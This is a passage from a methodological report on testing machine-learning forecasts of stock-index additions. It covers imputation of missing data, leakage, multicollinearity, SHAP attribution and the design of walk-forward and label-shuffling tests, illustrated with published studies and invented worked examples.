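Dividing the data carefully can't help with a rule that has only just taken effect, because there are too few cases to test on. Morningstar named five private companies that might be large enough for fast entry to the Nasdaq-100 if they listed in 2026. Even if all five had joined, a model that predicted all of them would have a 95% confidence interval for recall of 57% to 100%.

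## What do missing data and imputation do to the result?

Companies that are about to join or leave an index often have gaps in their records. Dropping the incomplete rows removes some of the already scarce events, while filling the gaps with estimates may introduce information that was not available at the time of the forecast.

### Why figures are missing

Statisticians sort missing data by what causes the gap, a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976.

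- **Missing completely at random:** the gap has nothing to do with the company. For example, a clerk at the data vendor skips a page of a filing.
- **Missing at random:** the gap depends only on facts that the researcher has. Small companies often have no analysts' forecasts, for example, and the researcher knows each company's size.
- **Missing not at random:** the gap depends on something the researcher can't see, often the missing figure itself. For example, a company delays its accounts because it made a large loss.

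The term "missing at random" is confusing because it describes gaps that follow a pattern in the recorded data, such as company size. A researcher can fill these gaps sensibly using figures from companies of the same size. That approach fails when companies withhold bad results, because the companies that did report had better ones. Suppose 20 of 500 companies delay their accounts after losing $100 million each, and the median company earned $150 million. Filling the gaps with the median would record each of those losses as a $150 million profit. Researchers can't tell from the data alone whether this has happened, because checking would require the missing figures.

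Young companies have gaps in their data because they lack history. Chen and McCoy (2022), in *Missing Values Handling for Machine Learning Portfolios*, studied 159 predictors of American share returns. In 1985, which they consider fairly representative, most accounting ratios were available for about 60 to 75% of companies, and a measure of five-year sales growth was available for about 40%. Takeover targets, which make up many index deletions, have gaps because they stop publishing accounts once the deal closes.

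Schneider (2026), in *Covariate-Indexed Inclusion Probabilities on Unbalanced Panels*, directly measured missing data for companies in trouble. Each row of the data describes one American company in one month, with 121 characteristics, and the event is a delisting for poor performance in the following month. Schneider removed rows that lacked more than a third of the characteristics. The last three lines of the table describe the remaining rows.

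| | All companies | Companies about to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rows removed for having too many gaps | 15% | 24% |
| Average share of characteristics missing | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Rows with no gaps at all | 32% | 14% |
| Rows missing volatility and similar short-term measures | 11% | about 33% |

The companies that Schneider removed were about 1.8 times as likely to fail as those that stayed. Keeping only complete rows would distort the data much more. It would leave 32% of the rows but only 14% of the failures (about 1,000 of about 7,400), so the base rate would fall from 0.25% to 0.11%.

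Dropping rows can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 20 companies join an index in a year, and researchers drop six of them because their data has gaps. A model that finds eight of the other 14 has a recall of 57%, but an investor who relied on it would have caught only eight of the 20, or 40%.

### The gaps in the Columbia data

Agrawal and colleagues do not explain why about a third of their companies dropped out. With 800 companies in each of 42 quarters, they would have had 33,600 rows. They had 22,870, and they mention removing only a few duplicates.

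The imputation method may account for some of the loss, because it averages a company's previous two quarters, which a newly listed company doesn't have. The team's sources covered 44 quarters, from 2013 to 2023, and the final data cover 42, which is consistent with the first two quarters having no earlier values to average. The team may have lost more companies when it matched several databases, because a company missing from one of them, perhaps for lack of analyst coverage, could have dropped out.

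If the lost rows were a random third, about 150 of the roughly 220 additions in the period would remain.

Total assets and trading volume were among the fields with 15 to 16% of their values missing, which is surprising for the largest American companies. Chen and McCoy found that predictors based on recent share-price and trading data were available for nearly every company. The gaps therefore probably arose when the team joined the databases, and a better match might have recovered the real figures.

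The same may be true of the monthly data that the team abandoned because about 85% of the values were missing. Companies publish accounts quarterly, so two out of three monthly rows have no new accounts. If 15% of the quarterly values are also missing, 72% of the monthly values will be blank. For most of those months, a forecaster would use the latest published accounts.

### Filling one gap

Suppose a company lost $40 million in the first quarter, $20 million in the second and $5 million in the third, then earned $90 million in the fourth. The third-quarter figure is missing from the database.

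| Method | Calculation | Filled value, $ million | Uses the fourth quarter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the previous two quarters | (−40 − 20) ÷ 2 | −30 | No |
| Last known value | −20 | −20 | No |
| Mean of all known quarters | (−40 − 20 + 90) ÷ 3 | 10 | Yes |
| Interpolation | (−20 + 90) ÷ 2 | 35 | Yes |

The last two methods turn a loss into a profit using a result that nobody knew in the third quarter. The S&P 500's rules require a profit in the latest quarter, so if the company joins the index after its profitable fourth quarter, it will appear in the filled-in data to have passed that test one quarter too early. A model could then learn to identify companies that will join the index from information that no forecaster would have had at the time.

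Agrawal and colleagues' method avoids this because it uses only past data, but its values are out of date. If a company grows by 5% a quarter, the mean of the previous two quarters is about 7% too low. Companies about to enter an index tend to be growing, so the method understates the figures for the companies that are most important for the model to identify. It also works badly for seasonal businesses, because a retailer's sales before Christmas are more like those of the same quarter a year earlier than those of the previous summer.

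The better way to fill in a missing quarter depends on how the figure changes over time. If it moves by independent steps, averaging the previous two quarters gives a typical error about 12% larger than carrying the last value forward. If it varies randomly around a stable level, averaging gives a typical error about 13% smaller. Total assets are closer to the first pattern, and quarterly cash flow may be closer to the second, so one method is unlikely to suit every column.

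### Civil-war forecasts

The clearest example of imputation ruining a comparison comes from political science. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 studies that forecast civil wars and had published their code and data. They found errors only in the four that had reported that machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression. In three of those four, by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019), the scores depended on data in which training and test rows had been imputed together.

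The table gives the AUROC before and after correction. If a study had several logistic regressions, the table shows the one with the highest corrected AUROC.

| Study | Model | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.75 |
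| Wang | Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| | AdaBoost (boosted trees) | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The advantage of machine learning disappeared in the first two studies and shrank to 0.01 in the third. When Kapoor and Narayanan replaced Wang's cross-validation with a test on later years, AdaBoost fell to 0.77, below the logistic regression's 0.80.

Muchlinski and colleagues' test data were missing more than 95% of their values, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values there. Their imputation program filled each gap using the other columns, including the one that recorded whether a war broke out. The program used the training rows to estimate how predictors such as agricultural exports differed between war and peace, then gave each test row values typical of its actual outcome. The random forest therefore needed only to recover the outcome from the filled-in values.

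This helped the forest more than the logistic regression because the filled-in values for peaceful cases lay in a narrow range. A forest can pick out a narrow range in the middle of a scale, but logistic regression gives each predictor a single weight, so its forecast can only rise or only fall as that predictor increases.

Kapoor and Narayanan also simulated a predictor that averages one standard deviation higher in cases of war than in cases of peace. With no missing values and equal numbers of war and peace cases, the best possible rule is right about 69% of the time. With 95% of the values missing, a forecast without leakage could be right only about 51% of the time. But when they filled in the missing values with Muchlinski and colleagues' method, measured accuracy rose as they deleted more data.

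The corrected scores in the two later studies may still be too high. Kapoor and Narayanan filled in missing values separately for the training and test rows, but they used the same program, which requires the outcomes. An index forecaster would repeat the original error by replacing missing values for stocks that joined the index with the average for those stocks.

The original data also had 777 rows that did not record whether a war had begun. Colaresi and Mahmood, and also Wang, reused a filled-in version that labeled these rows as peace. The equivalent mistake in an index forecast is to label a company a non-member because its name has no match in the membership list.

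### When imputing before the split does little harm

Many imputation methods ignore the outcome, which usually makes the bias much smaller. Sharma deleted 20% of the values at random from eight data sets and filled the gaps with column medians. Calculating the medians from all the rows, instead of only the training rows, lowered the AUROC by 0.001 on average, which could easily be chance.

Jaeger, Tierney and Simon (2020), in *When to Impute?*, tested a more elaborate method, which fills each gap using the most similar rows. They compared imputing once before cross-validation with imputing separately within each fold. In simulations where new rows resembled the old ones, both procedures estimated R² to within 0.003 of its true value of about 0.39, on average.

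The choice mattered more in small data sets. The two estimates typically differed by 0.012 to 0.021 with 100 training rows, but by only 0.001 with 5,000. When the new rows came from a group with different average values, however, the estimates still differed by about 0.01 with 5,000 rows, and imputing first made the score too optimistic. Share prices and profits shift across the whole market, so a new quarter can differ from earlier ones in the same way. An index forecaster therefore can't rely on a large data set to remove the bias.

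Imputing first has the advantage that its estimates vary less from sample to sample. In the simulations with new groups, this slightly outweighed the bias, giving an overall error of 0.056, compared with 0.057 for imputing within folds. The choice also made almost no difference to which settings performed best, and imputing within folds took about ten times as long. A researcher with a slow method could reasonably impute once while trying settings, then impute within each fold for the final score. Jaeger and colleagues did not test data missing not at random, which is the most likely kind of missing data for companies in distress.

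Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that preparing the data without using the outcome can still bias the validation score in either direction. They did not test imputation, but one of their examples shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose there are 20 equally common industries, 20 training companies and one held-out company, and the researcher merges every industry with a single company into "other". Counting the held-out company can raise its industry's total from one to two, so that the industry keeps its own category. A company that arrives later is not included in the count, so its industry is more likely to have been merged into "other". If the model is always right about industries that keep their own category, their formula gives an average squared error of 0.36 for the held-out company and 0.72 for a new one. With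 200 training companies, almost every industry has more than one company, and both errors are close to zero.

In another simulation by the same researchers, keeping only the predictors that varied most across all the rows made the cross-validated error too high. In some cases, a useful model looked worse than no model. The bias shrank with more rows but grew with more predictors.

Together, these studies suggest that imputing before the split does little harm when the method ignores the outcome, the data set has many rows for each predictor, and the test rows resemble the training rows. The imputation for the civil-war forecasts used the outcome, and the very large share of missing values made the harm worse.

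### Simple averages or elaborate estimates?

With many predictors, researchers have little choice but to fill in (impute) missing values. Chen and McCoy found that keeping only companies with complete data on the 125 best-covered predictors would remove 99% of companies. They compared two imputation methods. The simpler one fills each gap with the average across all companies in the same month, so it uses no information from later months. The other, expectation–maximisation (EM), fills the gaps using initial estimates of the averages and correlations, recalculates those estimates from the completed data, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

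Simple averages and EM gave almost the same results. A strategy that bought the shares with a neural network's best forecasts and bet against those with the worst earned 66% a year before trading costs with simple averages and 67% with EM. With larger companies given more weight, the returns were 37% and 39%. When Chen and McCoy fitted one model to companies of all sizes, EM often did worse on these weighted returns.

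EM has little information for estimating missing values because most predictors are only weakly correlated, and related ones tend to be missing together. The book-to-price and earnings-to-price ratios have a correlation of about 0.3, so knowing one would reduce the typical error in estimating the other by only about 5%. About 90% of the companies missing book-to-price are also missing earnings-to-price. Averaging a company's own previous two quarters could not fill most gaps in book-to-price either, because 81% of the companies missing the ratio in a given month had never had one.

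Other researchers defend more elaborate methods. Schneider cites Bryzgalova and colleagues (2025), who found that filling gaps with the median biases the filled-in values. They instead used a factor model, which summarises many characteristics with a few common patterns and estimates the missing values from those patterns. Freyberger and colleagues (2025) used regression to predict missing characteristics from the observed ones. Either method leaks future information if the researcher fits it to the whole history, so an index forecaster would have to refit it at each decision time.

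Filling in missing values more accurately doesn't always improve forecasts. Schneider's main model matched each incomplete company with the 32 most similar complete records from the training period and averaged over their values. Its score was the same to three decimal places when it replaced every missing value with the median rank instead.

The effect of imputation also depends on the type of model. On house-price data, Jaeger and colleagues found that a linear regression had an R² of 0.73 when missing values were filled in with simple averages and 0.77 when they were filled in using nearest neighbours. A random forest had an R² of 0.81 with either method, perhaps because a tree can separate out the rows that share the same filled-in value.

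### Using the gaps as predictors

A missingness indicator is an extra column that is 1 where a value was missing and 0 elsewhere. It lets a model treat a company with no reported profit differently from one that reported an average profit, which can help when a missing value is itself a sign of trouble.

Schneider tested median imputation with missing-value indicators in a logistic regression that uses eight standard predictors of company failure. One version trained only on complete rows. The other trained on every row, with each gap set to the median and marked by an indicator. This lowered the error score by 0.016, from about 1.20. For comparison, always forecasting the average failure rate scored 1.72. The gain was small but statistically significant, and the model now matched a logistic regression on all 121 characteristics. Schneider changed the training rows and the indicators at once,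 so the extra rows may have helped as much as the indicators.

Missing-value indicators can also reflect record-keeping habits that don't last. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) found that these indicators alone separated patients from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. Patients' records were missing about five times as many fields as healthy people's records. That pattern is unlikely to hold in a hospital that orders tests differently.

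In financial data, the meaning of a missing value can change over time. Before 1983, up to 44% of the values of Schneider's eight predictors were missing, compared with about 1% afterwards. A missing value from 1980 therefore mostly reflects how incomplete the database was, while one from 2020 is more likely to reflect something unusual about the company.

Choosing which characteristics to keep can leak information in a similar way. Schneider kept the 121 that were missing in less than 30% of rows over the whole period, 1963 to 2024. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which characteristics would later have few missing values. Applying the same limit within each training period would have left 47 to 93 characteristics for the tests from 1971 to 1987. After 2006, both rules keep the same characteristics. In those years the main model still beat the logistic regression that used all the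 characteristics, by 0.036 compared with 0.048 over the full period.

Missing data can also reveal a later event. Suppose a forecaster builds a row dated 30 September for a company that a rival buys on 20 October, before the third-quarter accounts are due. The database will never contain those accounts, so a missing-data indicator reveals the takeover and the resulting deletion from the index. Dropping the row is also a mistake, because it removes the deletion from the test. Using second-quarter accounts for every company avoids both errors, because those accounts were already public on 30 September.

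## What harm does multicollinearity do?

Even a complete data set can hold less information than its number of columns suggests, because many predictors of index membership partly measure company size. A company worth $100 billion usually has more assets, higher income, more trading in its shares and more analysts following it than one worth $10 billion.

A model can estimate the joint effect of strongly correlated predictors well, but the data contain little evidence for how to divide that effect among them, so the individual weights are unreliable. The forecasts often remain sound unless the correlations change after training.

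### Variance inflation

The variance inflation factor shows how much overlap adds to the uncertainty of one predictor's weight. It is

1 ÷ (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of that predictor's variation that the other predictors explain. With only two predictors, R² is the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or 1.96. The standard error grows with the square root of the factor, so it becomes 1.4 times as large. A correlation of 0.95 gives a factor of about 10 and a standard error 3.2 times as large. Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2013), in *Collinearity*, list 10 as the usual warning level.

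Checking predictors in pairs can miss multicollinearity. If a company has four divisions whose sales vary independently and by equal amounts, its total sales have a correlation of only 0.5 with each division's. But the four together determine the total exactly, so the total's variance inflation factor is infinite.

Having few events makes the inflation more damaging because the standard error is already large. In a logistic regression with modest effects, the standard error of a weight is roughly

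√{variance inflation factor ÷ [rows × base rate × (1 − base rate)]},

with the predictor measured in standard deviations.

| Joiners | Other rows | No correlation | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,180 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 11,800 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

When two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, a researcher needs 200 joiners to estimate a weight as precisely as 20 joiners would allow if the predictors were uncorrelated. With 20 joiners and the same correlation, the 95% interval for the effect on the odds runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about four times the estimate.

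### When the correlations change

Suppose that assets and trading volume each add 0.5 to a company's log-odds of joining the index for every standard deviation above average. The two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, and a model trained on 20 joiners gives them weights of 1.2 and −0.2. Each weight is wrong by about one standard error, but their sum is right. For a company two standard deviations above average on both, the true and fitted weights both add 2.0 to its log-odds.

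For a company with the same assets but average trading volume, the true weights add 1.0 to the log-odds and the fitted weights add 2.4. At a correlation of 0.95, such companies almost never occur. If a surge of trading in small companies' shares cut the correlation to 0.5, about one company in 22 would have a gap at least that wide between the two predictors. The typical error in log-odds would rise from 0.22 to 0.70, even though the true effects had not changed.

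Dormann and colleagues tested this on 4,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 rows and 21 predictors, 20 of which formed four correlated groups of five. They trained models with 23 methods and tested them on new data in which the correlations stayed the same, became somewhat stronger or weaker, changed unevenly, or disappeared.

Stronger correlation among the predictors in the training data did not generally make the forecasts worse, as long as the correlations stayed roughly the same. When the correlations changed unevenly or disappeared, errors rose substantially and varied much more between data sets. Only a model that already had the right predictors in the right form still forecast almost perfectly.

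Such changes also occur in real data. In weather records from four American cities, the correlation between temperature and rainfall shifted by about 0.2 over the decades and sometimes changed sign. The simulations used continuous outcomes, and Dormann and colleagues expected larger errors for yes-or-no outcomes. An index forecaster with 1,000 rows and a base rate of 1.7% would have only 17 joiners to learn from.

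### Stand-ins in random forests

Correlated predictors can still replace one another in a random forest, even though it has no weights to inflate. At each split, only a random selection of predictors is available to the tree. If market capitalisation is not among them, the tree may split on total assets instead.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated 12 predictors, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. When several predictors were available for a split, trees split first on one of those four, which had no effect of its own, more often than on uncorrelated predictors with strong effects, though later splits removed most of its advantage.

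These substitutions do not protect the forecasts. Dormann and colleagues found that tree-based models tolerated collinearity no better than regression did, and that the random forests' fit to their training data poorly predicted their accuracy on new data.

Overlap also affects permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when a researcher shuffles one predictor's values among the rows. Shuffling assets barely reduces accuracy if trading volume and income still indicate a company's size. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) showed that each predictor's importance falls towards zero faster as the number of correlated predictors grows, so a weaker but independent predictor can rank higher. The decline can be gradual, as in *Random Forests* (2008), where adding 20 near-copies of the most important predictor cut the group's highest score to about a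 third.

A researcher can avoid much of this harm by shuffling all the size measures together. In *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014), the importance of a correlated group exceeded the sum of its members' separate scores.

### How SHAP divides the credit

Agrawal and colleagues ranked their predictors with SHAP, which divides each forecast among the predictors. SHAP starts from the average forecast, fills in the predictors' values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the forecast. It then averages these changes over every possible order.

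The result depends on how the calculation fills in predictors it has not yet revealed. The interventional version ignores the revealed predictors when filling in the others, while the observational version uses values typical of companies with the same revealed values.

Suppose a model uses only trading volume, and each standard deviation of volume adds 1 to the log-odds. Market capitalisation is not in the model but has a correlation of 0.9 with volume. For a company one standard deviation above average on both:

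| | Credit to trading volume | Credit to market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 0 |
| Observational, volume revealed first | 1 | 0 |
| Observational, capitalisation revealed first | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Observational, average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The observational version gives almost half the credit to a column the model never used. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in a model of five-year mortality. Body mass index was not an input to the model, but it received observational credit because it was correlated with waist size and other inputs.

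Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the question. Interventional values were better at showing loan applicants which changes would lower a model's estimate of their risk, while observational values were better at finding the genes that determined a simulated drug response. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two can contradict each other and recommends the interventional version as the default for tree models. Neither version can show whether an index committee cares about trading volume or about the company size that volume reflects.

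The ranking can also change when a researcher retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained XGBoost models on simulated data with 50 random seeds. When predictors within a group had a correlation of 0.9, the order of two predictors from the same group differed between 48% of pairs of seeds, close to the 50% expected by chance. For two predictors from different groups, the order differed between less than 2% of pairs.

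Boosting itself is part of the cause. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), whichever correlated predictor a model happened to use first tended to keep gaining importance in later trees, while the predictions barely changed. Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models made the ranking of predictors much more stable.

Correlated features can still have a stable importance ranking. In a set of 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age always ranked higher because it was about three times as important. Caraker and colleagues also argue, less formally, that random forests are less prone to unstable rankings than boosted trees. Agrawal and colleagues could check their ranking by retraining the forest with different seeds and on different samples of companies.

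### Dropping overlapping columns

Agrawal and colleagues dropped columns with correlations above 0.7, and there is good evidence for this rule. In Dormann and colleagues' simulations, keeping the better predictor from each highly correlated pair was among the most accurate approaches, even when the correlations disappeared. However, the simulation design favoured the rule because usually only one predictor in a group affected the outcome. The remaining column also acts as a proxy for the ones removed, so a researcher who keeps trading volume and drops assets can't conclude that assets don't matter.

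Some correlated predictors also carry useful information of their own. In *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), removing one of the ten most important predictors because it was correlated with another often lowered performance.

Leaving out market capitalisation is harder to justify, because the S&P 500's rules set a minimum for it. Other columns can only approximate whether a company meets that minimum. Suppose they explain 81% of the variation in the natural logarithm of market capitalisation, which has a standard deviation of 1. A company with an estimated value of $22.7 billion, the minimum, could then easily be worth anything from $15 billion to $35 billion.

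Leaving out market capitalisation also works against the team's aim of finding influences other than size. Strobl and colleagues describe a similar problem with hospitals. Those with more surgical complications have higher death rates, but the link disappears among equally ill patients because severity of illness explains both. To learn whether analyst coverage matters apart from size, a researcher has to compare companies of similar size, which requires keeping market capitalisation in the analysis.

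Removing correlated columns does little about overfitting, although Agrawal and colleagues wrote that feature engineering and validation had "addressed" both multicollinearity and overfitting. Twenty-three useless predictors that are uncorrelated with each other have variance inflation factors of about 1, but a model can still find many chance patterns in them to fit. A near-copy of an existing column adds fewer new patterns than an unrelated column does. The team's tuned forest had no limit on tree depth and could split a group of only two rows, so it could still fit the training data very closely after the correlated columns were removed.

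### Choosing predictors before the split

The way a researcher chooses columns can create a serious leak. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) measured this on two cancer data sets in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. They chose the genes that best separated the groups, either once using all the samples or anew within each round of cross-validation.

| Data | Samples | Genes | Error, genes chosen on all samples | Error, genes chosen within each round |
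|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 62 | 2,000 | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 72 | 7,129 | 0% | about 5% |

They then shuffled the colon labels, so that no gene could predict them. When they chose the genes using all the samples, a classifier with 128 genes still had an error rate close to zero, and one with eight had an error rate of about 10%. When they chose the genes within each round instead, the error rate was 40 to 45%. Since 40 of the 62 samples were tumours, calling every sample a tumour would have been wrong only 35% of the time.

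The leak grows with the number of candidate predictors. With 20 joiners and 1,180 other rows, the best of 23 unrelated predictors will typically separate the groups by about 0.5 standard deviations by chance, and the best of 2,000 by about 0.8. An index forecaster with a few dozen columns therefore faces a smaller leak than a geneticist, but should still repeat the selection inside every fold.

Screening columns without using the label is usually less dangerous. Moscovich and Rosset quote a leading textbook that considers it safe before cross-validation, and they found some form of label-free preparation on the full data in seven of 20 *Science* papers that used cross-validation. The bias they measured is usually small when there are many rows per predictor. Agrawal and colleagues had about 1,000 per predictor, so calculating correlations on all the rows would probably have made little difference.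 But if a researcher keeps whichever column of a correlated pair better predicts membership, the screening uses the label and should be done separately on each fold's training data.

### Ridge, lasso and combined measures

Penalised regression limits overfitting more directly, by adding a penalty for large weights to the error that training minimises. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, while the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets some weights to exactly zero. Elastic net combines the two penalties.

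Suppose two nearly identical predictors need a combined weight of 1. The penalties for different ways of dividing it, before scaling, are:

| Weights | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

Ridge and elastic net favour splitting weight evenly between correlated predictors, which gives some protection if the correlation later weakens. The lasso penalty is the same however the weight is split, so small differences in the sample determine which predictor stays in the model.

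When events are few, chance can easily make the wrong predictor look better. Suppose companies joining an index exceed others by 1.0 standard deviations in assets and 0.9 in trading volume, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.9 within each group. With 20 joiners, volume will look like the better predictor in about one sample in six, and the lasso will then select it first. With 200 joiners, this will happen in about one sample in 1,000. If the two predictors are equally good, each is equally likely to be selected first, however many joiners there are.

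Other selection methods have the same weakness. Ambroise and McLachlan warned that repeating their gene selection on part of the data generally produces a list that shares only a few genes with the original. Caraker and colleagues point to stability selection as one remedy, in which the researcher repeats the selection on many subsamples and counts how often each predictor is chosen. If assets are chosen in 55% of subsamples and trading volume in 45%, the data support a size effect but do not show which measure of size to keep.

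In Dormann and colleagues' simulations, ridge and the lasso both performed well even when the correlations disappeared. Ridge was the only penalised method that still performed very well on the most complex relationship. Elastic net was slightly less accurate than either, though its software has improved since. All three require the researcher to tune the penalty strength, a setting that needs the same protection from selection bias as any other.

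Another option is to combine the size measures into one column. If four measures each have a correlation of 0.9 with true size and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.97. The model then needs one weight instead of four, which helps when events are scarce. But the more complex combinations Dormann and colleagues tested, including regression on principal components, mostly did no better than ordinary regression.

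Market capitalisation is the measure of size in the S&P 500's rules, so a forecaster can keep that column and express the others relative to it. The index provider does this in its liquidity test, which divides annual trading by float-adjusted capitalisation and requires a ratio of at least 0.75. A company with $20 billion of annual trading and a float-adjusted capitalisation of $25 billion passes with a ratio of 0.8, which its trading volume alone would not show.

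## What would a sound test of an index-change forecast look like?

A sound test fixes the label, the rival forecast and the cut-off before the researcher sees the scores, because a researcher who chooses them afterwards can pick whatever makes the model look best. Suppose a researcher tests forecasts of S&P 500 additions at 40 decision times, from the end of November 2015 to the end of August 2025. At the usual rate, about 210 companies would join the index in that period.

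### Choices to make before seeing any results

A sound test starts by defining the label, which determines what counts as an event. Counting only additions made at the index's quarterly rebalance would miss most additions. Preston (2025), in *Quarterly Changes May Not Be Constant*, found that around 90% of the nearly 800 changes since 1995 took place on other dates. A better label is 1 if the provider announces within three months of the decision time that the company will join, and 0 otherwise.

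The decision time should come before the usual announcements. S&P Dow Jones Indices announced its September 2026 changes on 4 September, so a forecast had to be dated before then, for example on 31 August, to rule out use of the announcement itself. Decision times at the end of February, May, August and November also give three-month windows that don't overlap, so the test needs no purging.

The next choice is the candidate list, which sets the base rate. One option is to list only companies that already meet the published criteria. Zincone, in *What Happens to a Stock When It Joins (or Leaves)*, screens the Russell 1000 this way for size, earnings, public float and liquidity. This can produce a short list. Refinitiv (2025) reported that the committee passed over 27 eligible companies in June 2025, including Carvana and Blue Owl Capital. But Zincone's screen leaves out companies that first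 qualify during the next three months, and it wrongly requires positive earnings from companies moving up from the MidCap 400.

The test therefore uses the 300 largest non-members at each decision time. If a company outside that list, such as a new spin-off, joins the index, it counts as a miss. Ignoring it would raise recall without improving the forecast.

The researcher then freezes the data by saving a dated copy of every input, along with the date each value became public. The researcher also records when each version of the index rules took effect, because the rules change. For example, S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P U.S. Indices Eligible Exchanges Methodology Update* (2026) was due to take effect in July, when a new exchange, TXSE, planned to start continuous trading. Applying the 2026 rules to 2016 would produce a list that nobody could have produced then.

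The last choice is the baseline, which here is rule replication. It names the ten largest companies that meet the criteria in force at the time. The model also names ten, so neither can find more additions just by naming more companies. Random guessing would be far too weak a baseline, because a model could beat it easily by learning only the eligibility rules. Ten names drawn at random from all 300 candidates would include a joiner about once in six quarters, while ten drawn from 27 eligible companies, five of which join, would include about two joiners every quarter.

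### Running the test

The researcher works through the 40 decision times in order:

1. Take all earlier decision times, going back to November 2005, as the training data.
2. Carry out every step that learns from data, such as imputation, rescaling and the choice of predictors, on the training data alone.
3. Choose the model and its settings with a second forward test inside the training data, and record every version tried.
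4. Name ten companies, save the list and move on to the next decision time.
5. When all 40 lists are complete, compare them with the announcements once.

Swapping the first two steps would let test rows influence the imputed values. Looking at the announcements before choosing the model would make them tuning data instead of test data.

The results should include the counts. These are invented:

| | Model | Rule replication |
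|---|---|---|
| Companies named | 400 | 400 |
| Hits | 84 | 63 |
| False alarms | 316 | 337 |
| Additions missed | 126 | 147 |

These figures give the model a precision of 21% and a recall of 40%, against 16% and 30% for rule replication. The researcher should also report how much the two lists overlap. Here, 50 of the additions appear on both lists, 34 only on the model's list, and 13 only on the rule-replication list.

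Reporting the number of events also makes a small sample obvious. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined a civil-war forecast with a reported AUROC of 0.85 and found that the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 civil-war studies they checked compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty.

### An interval for the gain

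The model found 21 more additions than rule replication, but part of that gain could be luck. Suppose the difference in hits varied across the 40 decision times like this:

| Model's hits minus rule replication's | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decision times | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

To get an interval, the researcher draws 40 decision times at random, allowing repeats, and adds up their differences. When this is repeated 10,000 times, the middle 95% of the totals runs from about 4 to 38 extra hits. The model is probably better than rule replication, but the gain could be anywhere from trivial to large.

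Resampling the 210 additions one by one would give an interval of 8 to 34, which is too narrow because it treats additions in the same quarter as independent. In this example, when the two lists disagree about additions in a quarter, the same list is right about all of them, as could happen if the committee favoured one industry that quarter. Resampling whole decision times keeps those linked results together. Resampling announcement dates would not work, because false alarms have no announcement date and quarters without additions would be left out.

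Errors in neighbouring quarters may also be linked, since a company that the model wrongly names in May will often be on its list again in August. In *QuantCortex*, a study of simulated fund portfolios, Chan and Lee (2026) dealt with a similar problem by resampling blocks of 21 consecutive trading days, then tried blocks of 5 and 63 days to see whether their conclusions depended on the length. An index forecaster could resample blocks of four quarters, but ten years contain only ten separate blocks, so the interval would be rough. The interval would also leave out the variation from retraining the model with a different random seed.

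### Shuffling the labels

A pipeline should do no better than chance when its labels are random. To check this, the researcher shuffles the labels among the 300 candidates at each decision time, so that a quarter with seven joiners still has seven, and reruns everything from imputation to the final score. If all 210 joiners were on the candidate lists, 400 random picks from the 12,000 test rows would contain seven joiners on average. If the picks in the shuffled runs average 25 joiners, information about the test labels is reaching the model, perhaps because the researcher created artificial joiners before splitting the data.

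The shuffled runs also give a p-value, which is

(k + 1) ÷ (M + 1),

where M is the number of shuffles and k is the number of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) used 200 shuffles and repeated its entire nested cross-validation each time. The smallest p-value it could obtain was 1/201, or 0.005.

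Repeating the model selection in every shuffle takes a lot of computation but is necessary. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a study of repeated measurements on the same people, the top 5% of shuffled runs scored at least 0.676 when the pipeline was fixed and at least 0.715 when selection was repeated in every shuffle. A real score of 0.70 would therefore have passed the test only with the fixed pipeline.

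The shuffling has to stay within each decision time because some quarters have many more additions than others. A model given the number of pending mergers might predict a busy quarter without distinguishing between candidates. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), a paper on checking statistical software, found that shuffling across groups of related rows gave invalid p-values, and proved that shuffling within groups gave valid ones in its setting. The method is only approximate for index data, because shuffling can make the same company "join" in two different quarters.

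A model that uses a leaked predictor will pass the label-shuffling test. Suppose the data include trading volume from after the announcement. Shuffling breaks the link between that volume and the labels, so the shuffled runs show no skill and the real score looks highly significant. To find this kind of leak, the researcher has to alter the data from after the decision time and check whether the forecasts change, as Zhang and colleagues did.

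### How long would a live test take?

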